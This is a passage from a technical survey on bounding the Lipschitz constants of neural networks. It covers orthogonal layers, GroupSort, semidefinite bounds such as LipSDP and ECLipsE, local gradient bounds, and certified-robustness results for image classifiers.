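- **Reparameterisation.** The program trains an unrestricted matrix θ and uses the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ as the weights, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions it is a rotation. Luo and colleagues describe a related formula, the Cayley transform, which replaces the exponential with a matrix inverse but can't produce orthogonal matrices that have −1 as an eigenvalue.
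- **Orthogonal updates.** Training starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal updates. Because each step is small, two to four terms of the exponential series are usually enough. Small errors still build up, so after each pass through the training data the method resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

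### What ReLU networks lose

Norm limits of this kind rule out some very simple functions. A ReLU network can compute the absolute value as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The network's Lipschitz constant is 1, but each of its two layers has 2-norm √2, so the product is 2. The ∞-norm product is also 2. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) proved that no ReLU network of any depth computing the same function has a smaller ∞-norm product.

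Their proof scores every piecewise-linear function of one variable by the total amount its slope changes from left to right, plus the sizes of its slopes at the far left and far right. The function x scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Applying a ReLU never raises the score, and a layer with ∞-norm c multiplies the largest score among its units by at most c. A network with layer product k therefore scores at most 2k. The absolute value scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so a network that computes it must have k of at least 2.

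More kinks widen the gap between the norm product and the exact constant. The double tent map T(T(x)) has slopes 0, 4, −4, 4, −4 and 0, which gives a score of 32. Any ReLU network that computes it has an ∞-norm product of at least 16, although the exact constant is 4. For a composition of ten tent maps, the product must be at least 4¹⁰, about a million, while the exact constant is 1,024.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved a related result for the 2-norm. If all layers have norm at most 1 and the gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, a ReLU network can only compute a linear function. The chain rule passes the gradient backwards through the layers, and none of them can lengthen it, so it must keep its full length at every layer to reach the input with length 1. A ReLU that is off zeroes its part of the gradient, so every unit that affects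 the output must stay on, which makes the network linear.

The same effect appears in training. Anil and colleagues trained networks on MNIST whose Lipschitz constant was guaranteed to be at most 10. The steepest slope of the ReLU network at the training images was only about 8, while the GroupSort network came much closer to 10. When the limit was tighter, the ReLU networks kept more of their units on. In the worst case, about 10% of units were on for every training image and so added no nonlinearity.

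### How GroupSort restores it

GroupSort only rearranges the values within each group, so it loses no length. With groups of two, a network can compute the absolute value with norm-1 layers:

1. Send x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). This layer has 2-norm 1.
2. Sort the pair, largest first. The result is (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. Multiply by the output weights (1/√2, −1/√2), which also have length 1. The result is |x|.

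To compare the units in higher dimensions, Anil and colleagues trained norm-constrained networks on a task whose ideal solution is a cone with slope 1 and where a perfect score is 1. With 512 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks scored 0.46, networks that sort in pairs scored 0.72, and networks that sort a whole layer at once scored 1.00. With seven layers, the ReLU score rose only to 0.49.

Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks with ∞-norm limits on the layers can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed and bounded set. They build complicated functions by taking maxima and minima of simpler ones. To take the maximum of two networks, they place them side by side, sort the two outputs and keep the larger. Stacking two matrices doesn't raise the ∞-norm, but it can raise the 2-norm, so the proof doesn't work for 2-norm limits, and they left that case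 open.

ReLU networks can also recover the lost functions if each layer passes its input along directly. For example, the layer x − 2 ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but adding the bounds of its two terms gives 3. The bound of 1 therefore has to be proved for the layer as a whole. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that ReLU networks made of such layers can approximate any function with one output and Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded set.

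Without norm limits, ordinary ReLU networks learn the absolute value well. Splittgerber trained a ReLU network and a GroupSort network on samples of |x|, each from 20 random starting points, and computed their exact Lipschitz constants with ExLipBaB. Both types fitted the data equally well.

| Units | Exact constant (average) | Product (average) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.15 | 3.12 |
| GroupSort | 1.01 | 1.62 |

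The ReLU networks were nearly as flat as they could be, so the limitation comes from controlling the constant through layer norms. GroupSort alone doesn't make the product of the layer norms tight, because the weights also have to be close to orthogonal. With GroupSort, the product was still 60% too high in this test, and on the abalone data it was looser for the GroupSort network than for the ReLU network.

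### What the guarantee buys and costs

Once the constant is known, a single evaluation of the network gives the margin and therefore the certified radius. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around the same photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a guaranteed constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

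Training must also produce large margins, or the certificates will be valid but cover only a tiny radius. A common objective therefore penalises every training example whose margin is too small for the target radius.

Researchers measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The table shows results collected by Hu and colleagues for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and three related settings. AOL uses nearly orthogonal layers, and BRONet, from 2025, uses exactly orthogonal ones. All numbers are percentages except the parameter counts, and the radii are Euclidean.

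| Data | Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 plus generated images | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 |
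| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy and certified 41.2% of images at radius 36/255. A second model, trained for radius 1, reached 41.0% accuracy and certified 22.4% of images. Ordinary classifiers exceed 80% accuracy on ImageNet, so the guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy on harder data. There is also a tradeoff between accuracy and certification at large radii. AOL is the least accurate of the CIFAR-10 networks, but it certifies more images at 108/255 than any other network trained without generated images.

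The certified perturbations are small. A Euclidean distance of 36/255 can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of 255 brightness steps, or change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, by less than one step each.

Much larger radii are possible in principle. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 in Euclidean distance from the nearest image of another class. A function with a small enough Lipschitz constant could therefore classify all of these correctly and certify each at a radius of about 2.3, some 16 times 36/255. They construct such a function from distances to the stored examples, but expect it to do poorly on new images. The difficulty is learning a function this flat that is also accurate on new data. Extra data helps. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% certified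 accuracy.

The extra computing time is now less of an obstacle. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, reports that orthogonal convolutions are about 10% slower than ordinary ones at ImageNet scale. LipNeXt avoids convolutions and mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting parts of the image, which preserves lengths exactly. Its one-billion-parameter model took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet on the same kind of machine. But LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues point out that the guarantee then depends on rounding throughout the computation.

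The approach also restricts the choice of network. For a network already trained without norm limits, it can give only the loose product bound. It also excludes standard transformers, because their attention layers multiply functions of the input together, so the slope grows without limit as the input grows. Researchers have designed attention layers with a finite constant, but according to Brau and colleagues, the certified radii of transformers are not yet comparable to those of convolutional networks.

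## Bounds from semidefinite programming

The product of layer norms does not use the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) use this fact in a method called LipSDP, which describes each unit by one quadratic inequality and combines these inequalities into a single certificate for the whole network. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, no other method with a polynomial running time gives tighter upper bounds.

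### One inequality per unit

Take two inputs that differ by Δx. Between them, the value entering a unit changes by some amount p, and the unit's output changes by q. Since the slope is between 0 and 1, q lies between 0 and p, which means that

q(p − q) ≥ 0.

For example, if a ReLU's input rises from −1 to 3, its output rises from 0 to 3, so p = 4, q = 3 and the product is 3. LipSDP uses no other property of the unit.

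Now take a network with one hidden layer, so that p = W₁Δx and the output changes by W₂q. To prove that the Lipschitz constant for the 2-norm is at most √ρ, it is enough to find multipliers λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them negative, such that

‖W₂q‖² + 2λ₁q₁(p₁ − q₁) + ⋯ + 2λₙqₙ(pₙ − qₙ) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for every Δx and every q. The terms with multipliers are never negative for changes that the network can produce, so dropping them leaves ‖W₂q‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖².

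The inequality must hold even for vectors q that no ReLU layer could produce. This sounds like a harder requirement, but it is easier to check, because it says only that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. If T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers, the condition is

( −ρI, W₁ᵀT ; TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ) ⪯ 0,

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks and ⪯ 0 means "has no positive eigenvalue". Multiplying the matrix on both sides by the stacked vector (Δx, q) shows what each block contributes:

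- −ρI gives −ρ‖Δx‖², the bound to be proved.
- W₂ᵀW₂ gives ‖W₂q‖², the squared change in the output.
- W₁ᵀT and TW₁ together give the terms 2λᵢqᵢpᵢ.
- −2T gives the terms −2λᵢqᵢ².

Both ρ and the multipliers enter the matrix linearly, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. Solvers can find its minimum to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that the inequality always has a solution. Setting every multiplier to ‖W₂‖² gives a bound no larger than the product of the layer norms, so the LipSDP bound never exceeds that product.

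### The certificate for the example network

For the network f with seven pieces, write the input change as (u, v). The three units receive the changes u + v, u − v and u, and the output changes by q₁ + q₂ − q₃. The best multipliers are all 2, and the smallest ρ is 4. The proof is an identity that one can check by expanding both sides:

4(u² + v²) − (q₁ + q₂ − q₃)² − 4[q₁(u + v − q₁) + q₂(u − v − q₂) + q₃(u − q₃)]
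= (2u − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)² + (2v − q₁ + q₂)² + (q₁ − q₂)² + 2q₃².

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so neither it nor the bracket on the left is ever negative. The squared output change is therefore at most 4(u² + v²), and the Lipschitz constant is at most 2. The product of the layer norms is 3, and the exact constant is √2.

A simpler argument gives the same number for f. A slope between 0 and 1 is ½ plus a correction of size at most ½. The Jacobian is therefore ½W₂W₁ + ½W₂SW₁, where S is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1, so the Jacobian's norm is at most ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. For f this is ½ · 1 + ½ · 3 = 2. The product bound comes from treating the whole slope as a correction of size at most 1, so it doesn't account for the cancellation inside W₂W₁.

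### Why the bound cannot go lower

Both sides of the identity are zero when the input change is (1, 0) and q = (1, 1, 0). These are the changes f would produce if the first two units were on and the third were off, but no input produces this pattern (110).

No other choice of multipliers would bring the LipSDP bound below the free-pattern bound. A linear unit with a fixed slope between 0 and 1 also satisfies q(p − q) ≥ 0, so any certificate for the ReLU network remains valid when each ReLU is replaced with such a unit. The certified bound must therefore hold for every choice of slopes in [0, 1], including those that attain the free-pattern bound.

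The biases don't appear in LipSDP's matrix because they cancel when we subtract the pre-activations at two inputs. If the last unit of f were ReLU(x₁ − 1) instead of ReLU(x₁ + 1), the pattern 110 would occur at (0.5, 0), and the exact constant would be 2. The matrices are the same for both networks, so LipSDP's bound must be at least 2 for both.

The LipSDP bound can even exceed the free-pattern bound. For the network built from a triangle in the maximum cut reduction, the exact constant and the free-pattern bound are both √2, about 1.41, but LipSDP gives 1.5. Some such gap is unavoidable unless P = NP, because the free-pattern bound is NP-hard to compute.

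### Deeper networks

With more hidden layers, LipSDP adds the inequalities for all units in all layers. For two hidden layers with multiplier matrices T₁ and T₂, the condition is

( −ρI, W₁ᵀT₁, 0 ; T₁W₁, −2T₁, W₂ᵀT₂ ; 0, T₂W₂, W₃ᵀW₃ − 2T₂ ) ⪯ 0.

The matrix has one block row for the input and one for each hidden layer, and only neighbouring layers share a nonzero block.

Fazlyab and colleagues call the version with one multiplier per unit LipSDP-Neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses a single multiplier for all units in a layer, which is faster but can be looser. For the tent map T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2), LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of 4, LipSDP-Layer gives 4.16 and the product of layer norms gives 6.32, while the exact constant is 2. For f the two versions give the same bound, because the best multipliers are equal.

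Unreachable activation patterns loosen the bound more as depth grows. The ten-layer tent map has an exact Lipschitz constant of 1,024, but LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of 4¹⁰, or about a million, which is 1,024 times the exact value. This is still about a hundred times smaller than the product of the layer norms, which is about 102 million.

Converting the bound from the 2-norm to another norm can loosen it further. For the ∞-norm on inputs, the bound for f becomes 2√2, about 2.83, while the exact constant is 2.

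### The version that is not a valid bound

The 2019 paper also proposed a third version, LipSDP-Network, which adds an inequality for every pair of units:

(qᵢ − qⱼ)[(pᵢ − pⱼ) − (qᵢ − qⱼ)] ≥ 0.

The reasoning was that all units apply the same function, so a line between any two points on its graph has a slope between 0 and 1. But p and q are already changes between two inputs, so pᵢ − pⱼ and qᵢ − qⱼ are differences between changes, which don't generally correspond to two points on the graph.

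Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved the inequality with two ReLUs. Suppose that the first unit's incoming value rises from −1.5 to 0 and the second's from 0 to 1. Then p = (1.5, 1) and q = (0, 1), and the left-hand side is −1 · (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (The paper prints −2 for an expression equal to twice this, which should be −3. The sign is what matters.)

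They also give a complete network for which the certificate fails. It uses two tanh units, which are smooth and S-shaped with slopes between 0 and 1, and it computes

tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

This function closely follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. Both units always receive the same change, so p₁ − p₂ = 0 and the false inequality becomes −(q₁ − q₂)² ≥ 0. That forces q₁ = q₂, which would mean the output never changes. LipSDP-Network therefore certifies any positive number as an upper bound. The same happens with ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), whose exact constant is 1.

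Fazlyab and colleagues described LipSDP-Network as their most accurate version and reported that its bounds almost coincided with a simple lower bound. Because its constraints include a false inequality, this closeness is not evidence of accuracy. Pauli and colleagues restated the theorem for diagonal T only, under which LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid.

The invalid version, LipSDP-Network, was still in use in 2026, when Splittgerber ran it on ReLU networks whose exact constants ExLipBaB had computed. On the bike-sharing network it returned 5,895, while the exact constant is 10,802. A certified radius based on the lower number would be 1.8 times too large. On the small wine network it returned 1.30, while the exact constant is 1.74 and LipSDP-Neuron gave a valid bound of 1.84. The false inequality probably caused both errors, although numerical trouble in the solver may have contributed,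 since the two valid versions failed to converge on the bike-sharing network. On the abalone network, LipSDP-Network returned 11.22 against an exact 11.21, so a good result on one network doesn't show that it is reliable on another.

### How the cost grows

Fazlyab and colleagues timed LipSDP-Neuron on networks with one hidden layer. It took 5 seconds for 500 units, 82 seconds for 1,500 and 735 seconds for 3,000, so doubling the units from 1,500 to 3,000 multiplied the time by about nine. LipSDP-Layer took 473 seconds for the largest network.

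For h hidden layers of m units each, the matrix has about hm rows and there are hm multipliers. According to *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), solving such a program takes O(h⁴m⁴) time. This is polynomial, but far too slow for an image classifier with hundreds of thousands of units.

The simplest remedy is to split the network into groups of consecutive layers, bound each group separately and multiply the results. With groups of five layers, Fazlyab and colleagues processed a network of 500 layers and 50,000 units in about 12 minutes. Each split loosens the bound somewhat, because the certificate no longer accounts for how the layers on either side interact. If every group is a single layer, the bound is just the product of the layer norms. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) proves that the semidefinite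 program for a single layer returns exactly the square of that layer's norm.

ECLipsE also goes layer by layer, but it passes more than one number from each layer to the next. For the first hidden layer, the slope inequalities imply that

q · M₁q ≤ ‖Δx‖²,

where the matrix M₁ depends on W₁ and on the multipliers. The changes that an input change of length 1 can produce in this layer therefore lie inside an ellipsoid. The next layer starts from that ellipsoid in the same way as the first layer started from the unit ball, which gives a matrix M₂, and so on. The final bound is the largest output change over the last ellipsoid. A single norm would replace each ellipsoid with a ball and forget which directions the layer stretches most.

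Xu and Sivaranjani prove that this chain of small inequalities is equivalent to the large one. However, ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers by looking only one layer ahead, so it may miss the best overall combination. It runs in O(hm⁴) time. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it with a formula instead of a semidefinite program, which reduces the running time to O(hm³). On the example network f, ECLipsE gives the same bound of 2 as LipSDP because f has only one hidden layer. ECLipsE-Fast gives √5, about 2.24.

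The following results are for random ReLU networks with 80 units per layer. Each bound is reported as a fraction of the product of the layer norms. The time limit was 15 minutes on a laptop.

| Layers | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.765 (303 s) | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.878 (125 s) | 0.881 (0.05 s) |
| 30 | over 15 min | 0.738 (43 s) | 0.861 (393 s) | 0.864 (0.06 s) |
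| 50 | over 15 min | 0.670 (82 s) | over 15 min | 0.823 (0.09 s) |
| 100 | over 15 min | 0.557 (157 s) | over 15 min | 0.751 (0.14 s) |

Looking only one layer ahead loosens the bound very little here. With 20 layers, ECLipsE's bound is less than 0.1% above LipSDP-Neuron's. But even with 100 layers, ECLipsE improves on the product by a factor of only 1.8. Nobody knows the exact constants of these networks, so the remaining error could be large.

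ECLipsE is still slow for wide networks. On networks with 50 layers, it exceeded a 30-minute limit once the layers had 300 units, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds with 1,000 units per layer.

### Sparsity, convolution and gradient methods

Most blocks of the large matrix are zero, because only neighbouring layers interact. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses this pattern to divide the matrix inequality into smaller overlapping ones. The method, Chordal-LipSDP, also lets users couple nearby units over a range set by a parameter τ. Xu and Sivaranjani warn that only τ = 0 (no coupling) gives a valid bound. The other settings have the same error as LipSDP-Network.

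LipDiff, from 2024, turns the semidefinite program into an eigenvalue problem that gradient methods can handle on GPUs. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, it ran on two GPUs but gave poor bounds. For networks with 80 units per layer, its bound was larger than the product of the layer norms, by a factor of 1.7 with 20 layers and 156 with 30.

LipSDP can handle convolutional layers written as ordinary matrices, but these matrices are very large. Xu and Sivaranjani mention two methods that instead derive a separate inequality for each layer and cover both convolutional and fully connected networks. They expect methods designed around the structure of convolutions to do better than their own.

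Semidefinite bounds can also guide training. If the multipliers stay fixed, one can rewrite the matrix inequality so that it is linear in the weights. Pauli and colleagues alternate between ordinary training steps and a semidefinite program that moves the weights towards satisfying a chosen Lipschitz bound. Having to solve a new program in each round limits the method to small networks.

### Sorting units

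The original method doesn't cover GroupSort because its slope inequality applies to one unit at a time, and each GroupSort output depends on several inputs. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) replaces the slope inequality with constraints based on properties of sorting. For example, sorting a pair never changes its sum, and sorting each of two pairs never increases the distance between them.

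Splittgerber compared this extension with exact constants. The table also includes the one ReLU network for which he reports a bound from LipSDP-Neuron.

| Data | Units | Product | Semidefinite bound | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 12 units per layer | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| Wine, 12 units per layer | GroupSort | 3.78 | 2.87 | 2.79 |
| Wine, 24 units per layer | GroupSort | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 |
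| Abalone | GroupSort | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 |
| Bike sharing | GroupSort | 13,145 | 9,946 | unfinished |

On the wine data, the semidefinite bounds are 3% to 11% above the exact constants, but on the abalone data the bound is almost twice the exact constant. All the networks are small, and a user could not have predicted from the table which bound would be loose.

Each GroupSort bound took less than 0.02 seconds to compute. LipSDP-Neuron took 27 seconds on the ReLU wine network, which has only 24 hidden units, while the exact computation took 37 seconds. Fazlyab and colleagues handled 500 units in 5 seconds, so the slow run was probably due more to the software or the solver's difficulties than to the size of the network.

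### Using a bounded region

LipSDP bounds only the global constant. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, adapt the layer-by-layer approach to a ball of inputs by giving each unit its own range of slopes. The method works through the layers as follows:

1. Compute every unit's incoming value at the centre of the ball.
2. Use the multipliers from the earlier layers to bound how fast each of these values can change.
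3. Multiply that rate by the ball's radius to get a range for each incoming value.
4. If a ReLU's range is entirely positive, set its slope to 1. If the range is entirely negative, set the slope to 0. Otherwise, keep the slope between 0 and 1.
5. Choose the layer's multipliers using these slopes, and go on to the next layer.

For f on the ball of radius 0.5 around the origin, the third unit is always on, as in the small box from earlier, so q₃ = u. With multipliers of 1 for the other two units, the certificate reduces to a single square:

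(u² + v²) − (q₁ + q₂ − u)² − 2[q₁(u + v − q₁) + q₂(u − v − q₂)] = (v − q₁ + q₂)².

The bound is therefore 1, which is the exact local constant. Fixing one slope has ruled out every pattern in which the third unit is off, including 110.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrowing a unit's range of slopes never loosens the best bound from the full matrix inequality. The layer-by-layer method may not find the best multipliers, so its bound could still loosen. Its cost still grows only linearly with depth. In their experiments on small balls, the bounds came close to the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, a lower bound on the local constant.

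Because of numerical errors, a solver can stop at multipliers that slightly violate the inequality, in which case the resulting number is not a proven bound. Their program therefore checks the inequality directly after each layer and, if the inequality does not hold, uses a simpler method such as the closed formula.

On a large region, most ReLUs remain undecided, so the local method gains little. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes the same weakness in other methods based on the ranges of units.

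### Polynomial optimisation

LiPopt, from 2020, starts from the fact that the slope of a network is a polynomial. For f, the slope in the direction (v₁, v₂) is

(a₁ + a₂ − a₃)v₁ + (a₁ − a₂)v₂,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the slopes of the units. To prove that a polynomial never exceeds c on a region, one can write c minus the polynomial as a combination of terms that are clearly nonnegative there, such as squares and products of the constraints. Allowing terms of higher degree gives a series of relaxations, each at least as tight as the one before. On bounded regions, and under mild conditions, the bounds converge to the true maximum of the polynomial problem.

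The amount of computation rises steeply with the degree. A polynomial in 100 variables can have up to 5,151 terms if its degree is 2, and about 4.6 million if its degree is 4. LiPopt therefore relies on the network being sparse, which makes many of these terms unnecessary.

*Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) describes LiPopt as a method for local constants of networks with smooth units, and mentions a later extension to ReLUs. A ReLU's state a and its incoming value z satisfy

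a(a − 1) = 0 and (a − ½)z ≥ 0.

The first condition makes a either 0 or 1, and the second makes it agree with the sign of z. Since z depends on the input and the biases, these conditions exclude the pattern 110 in f, which LipSDP cannot exclude. A high enough degree could therefore bring the bound for f below 2 and towards √2, but the program would soon become too large to solve for a network with many units.

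## Estimates within a bounded input region

A global bound has to allow for every unit being on or off. In a small region, many units can't switch, so their slopes are fixed and only the slopes of the remaining units need bounding. This doesn't require enumerating activation patterns, and it has produced upper bounds for image networks with tens of thousands of units.

### Finding the undecided units

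Suppose each input coordinate can move at most r from the centre of the region. As in LipMIP, a first-layer unit can't switch on or off within the region if the absolute value of its pre-activation at the centre is greater than r times the sum of its absolute weights.

At the point (3, 0), the three units of the example network f receive 3, 3 and 4, and the absolute values of their weights add up to 2, 2 and 1. All three units therefore stay on for any r below 1.5, and a single gradient gives the exact local constant of 1. At the origin, the first two units receive 0, so each is on for some nearby inputs and off for others, however small r is.

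For deeper layers, intervals are often too loose. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, instead enclose each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. If the incoming value z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ s·(z − l), where s = u/(u − l).

For z between −1 and 3, the lower line is 0.75z and the upper line is 0.75(z + 1). Substituting such lines layer by layer bounds each deeper unit's incoming value between two linear functions of the input. The extremes of these functions over a ball or a box have a simple formula.

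### Carrying the bounds to the gradient

The same paper introduces Fast-Lip, which bounds each entry of the gradient separately. With one hidden layer and one output, an entry is a sum with one term per unit, the unit's input weight times its output weight. Fast-Lip works as follows:

1. Add up the terms of the units that are always on, and leave out those that are always off.
2. For an upper bound on the entry, add the positive terms of the undecided units. For a lower bound, add the negative ones.
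3. Replace each entry with the larger of its two bounds in absolute value, and compute the dual norm of the resulting vector.

For deeper networks, the method repeats steps 1 and 2 layer by layer, with intervals in place of the known weights. Starting from the output takes less computation because a classifier usually has far fewer outputs than inputs.

On the box where x₁ and x₂ lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the third unit of f is always on and the gradient is (a₁ + a₂ − 1, a₁ − a₂). All four patterns of the two undecided units are reachable and give gradients of length 1, so the exact constant is 1. Fast-Lip gives √2 because both entries range from −1 to 1. The whole error therefore comes from step 3, which combines the extreme values of the two entries even though no pattern reaches both at once. For the 1-norm on inputs the bound is 1, which is exact, and for the ∞-norm it is 2 instead of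 1.

### Keeping related terms together

Interval arithmetic also loses information between layers. Suppose two units receive the same derivative J, which lies between 3 and 5, and a gradient entry is 3aJ − 3J, where a is the state of the undecided unit. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3 · 5 − 3 · 3 = 6, using J = 5 in the first term and J = 3 in the second. But J has the same value in both terms and is positive, so the entry is at most 0, which it reaches when a = 1.

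*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) uses this observation throughout the network. Where the sign of the derivative arriving at an undecided unit is known, the algorithm sets the unit to its worst state and merges it into the neighbouring weight matrices. It then repeats the step on the resulting network, which has one fewer layer. Where the sign is unknown, it uses intervals instead.

RecurJac's recursion multiplies the computation Fast-Lip needs by at most the number of layers. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with 7,808 hidden units, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds per local constant on one processor core, while Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds. Versions of the recursion that start from the input were sometimes slightly tighter but took an hour or more.

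Where a derivative could have either sign, RecurJac uses interval bounds, while the method of Shi and colleagues uses linear bounds. Their method also needs a linear bound on absolute values, because the ∞-norm Lipschitz constant is a sum of them. For example, if a gradient entry g lies between −1 and 3, then |g| is at most (g + 3)/2, the line through the values of |g| at the two endpoints.

On the small box, this at first leaves the ∞-norm bound for f at 2, because both gradient entries range between −1 and 1, where the line is flat. After one split, with the first unit on, the gradient is (a₂, 1 − a₂). Neither entry is negative, so their absolute values sum to a₂ + (1 − a₂) = 1. The other half also gives 1, so a single split makes the bound exact. Using separate intervals for the entries would still give 2 on both halves.

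### How the bounds loosen

As the region grows, more units become undecided, and the looser bounds on early layers make the bounds on later layers even looser. For f, the Fast-Lip bound on a box around the origin is √2 until the half-width reaches 1. Beyond that, the third unit is also undecided, and the bound jumps to √5, while the exact constant rises from 1 to √2.

Zhang and colleagues found that the RecurJac bound also stops growing on trained networks once the region is large enough, and it then becomes a global bound. This global bound was still orders of magnitude below the product of layer norms.

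Shi and colleagues measured the growth around one input of a network with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units. The radii and constants are for the ∞-norm.

| Radius | Exact | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Linear bounds with splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | unfinished | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | unfinished | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

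Computing the linear bounds without splits took between 4 and 7 seconds at every radius. The exact computation with LipMIP took 8 seconds at the smallest radius and 404 seconds at the next, and it had not finished after 1,000 seconds at the two largest radii.

At radius 0.2, the product of layer norms gives a bound of 33.0, which is tighter than RecurJac's bound and the linear bounds without splits. LipSDP gives a still tighter bound of 27.3, even after conversion from the 2-norm. All of these are upper bounds, so a user can compute several and keep the smallest.

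Depth has a similar effect. For a network with seven hidden layers of 32 units, the product was 181, RecurJac gave 195 and the linear bounds gave 35.6, or 30.3 with splits. On the shallowest network in that test, with one hidden layer, RecurJac was slightly tighter than the unsplit linear bounds, at 15.45 against 16.00. Shi and colleagues prove that their relaxation of each unit is tighter than RecurJac's, but their proof applies only when both methods start with the same undecided units. The two programs probably bounded the units' inputs differently.

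A certificate can use local constants for balls of increasing radius instead of one constant for the whole ball. If L(t) is the local constant for the ball of radius t around an input, then moving a distance R from that input changes the output by at most the integral of L(t) from 0 to R. Zhang and colleagues approximate this integral from above with 30 steps. For f at the point (3, 0), using one constant for the ball of radius 5 reduces the certified radius from 2 to 1.41, because the ball reaches a piece of slope √2. The integral includes that slope only from a distance of about 4.12 onwards, so the certified radius stays at 2.

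### Image networks

The linear bounds also work for convolutional networks, without writing each convolution out as a large matrix. The following results are averages over 100 test images, computed on one graphics processor without splits. For the RecurJac values, Shi and colleagues implemented RecurJac's looser relaxation in their own program, because the original RecurJac program could not handle networks of this size.

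| Data | Convolutional layers | Product of layer norms | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2 | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4 | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

The larger CIFAR-10 network has about 94,000 hidden units. Its linear bound is about a million, which is about 350 times smaller than the product but still too large to be of much use. With a margin of 10 between the top two classes, the bound would certify a radius of about 0.000005, while one brightness step is 0.004 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Nobody knows how much of the bound is due to looseness and how much to the network's steepness.

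Linear bounds treat each entry separately, which suits the ∞-norm, and Shi and colleagues expect much looser results for the 2-norm.

### Lower bounds from sampled gradients

The gradient norm at any point where the network is differentiable is a lower bound on the constant and takes one forward and one backward pass to compute. The simplest estimator computes this norm at many random points and keeps the largest value.

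Random points can easily miss a small steep piece. On the box where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1.01 and 1.01, the exact constant of f is √2, but the two pieces with that slope are triangles in the corners that cover only 0.0025% of the area. A thousand random points have a 2.4% chance of hitting either triangle, and if they all miss, the estimate is 1.

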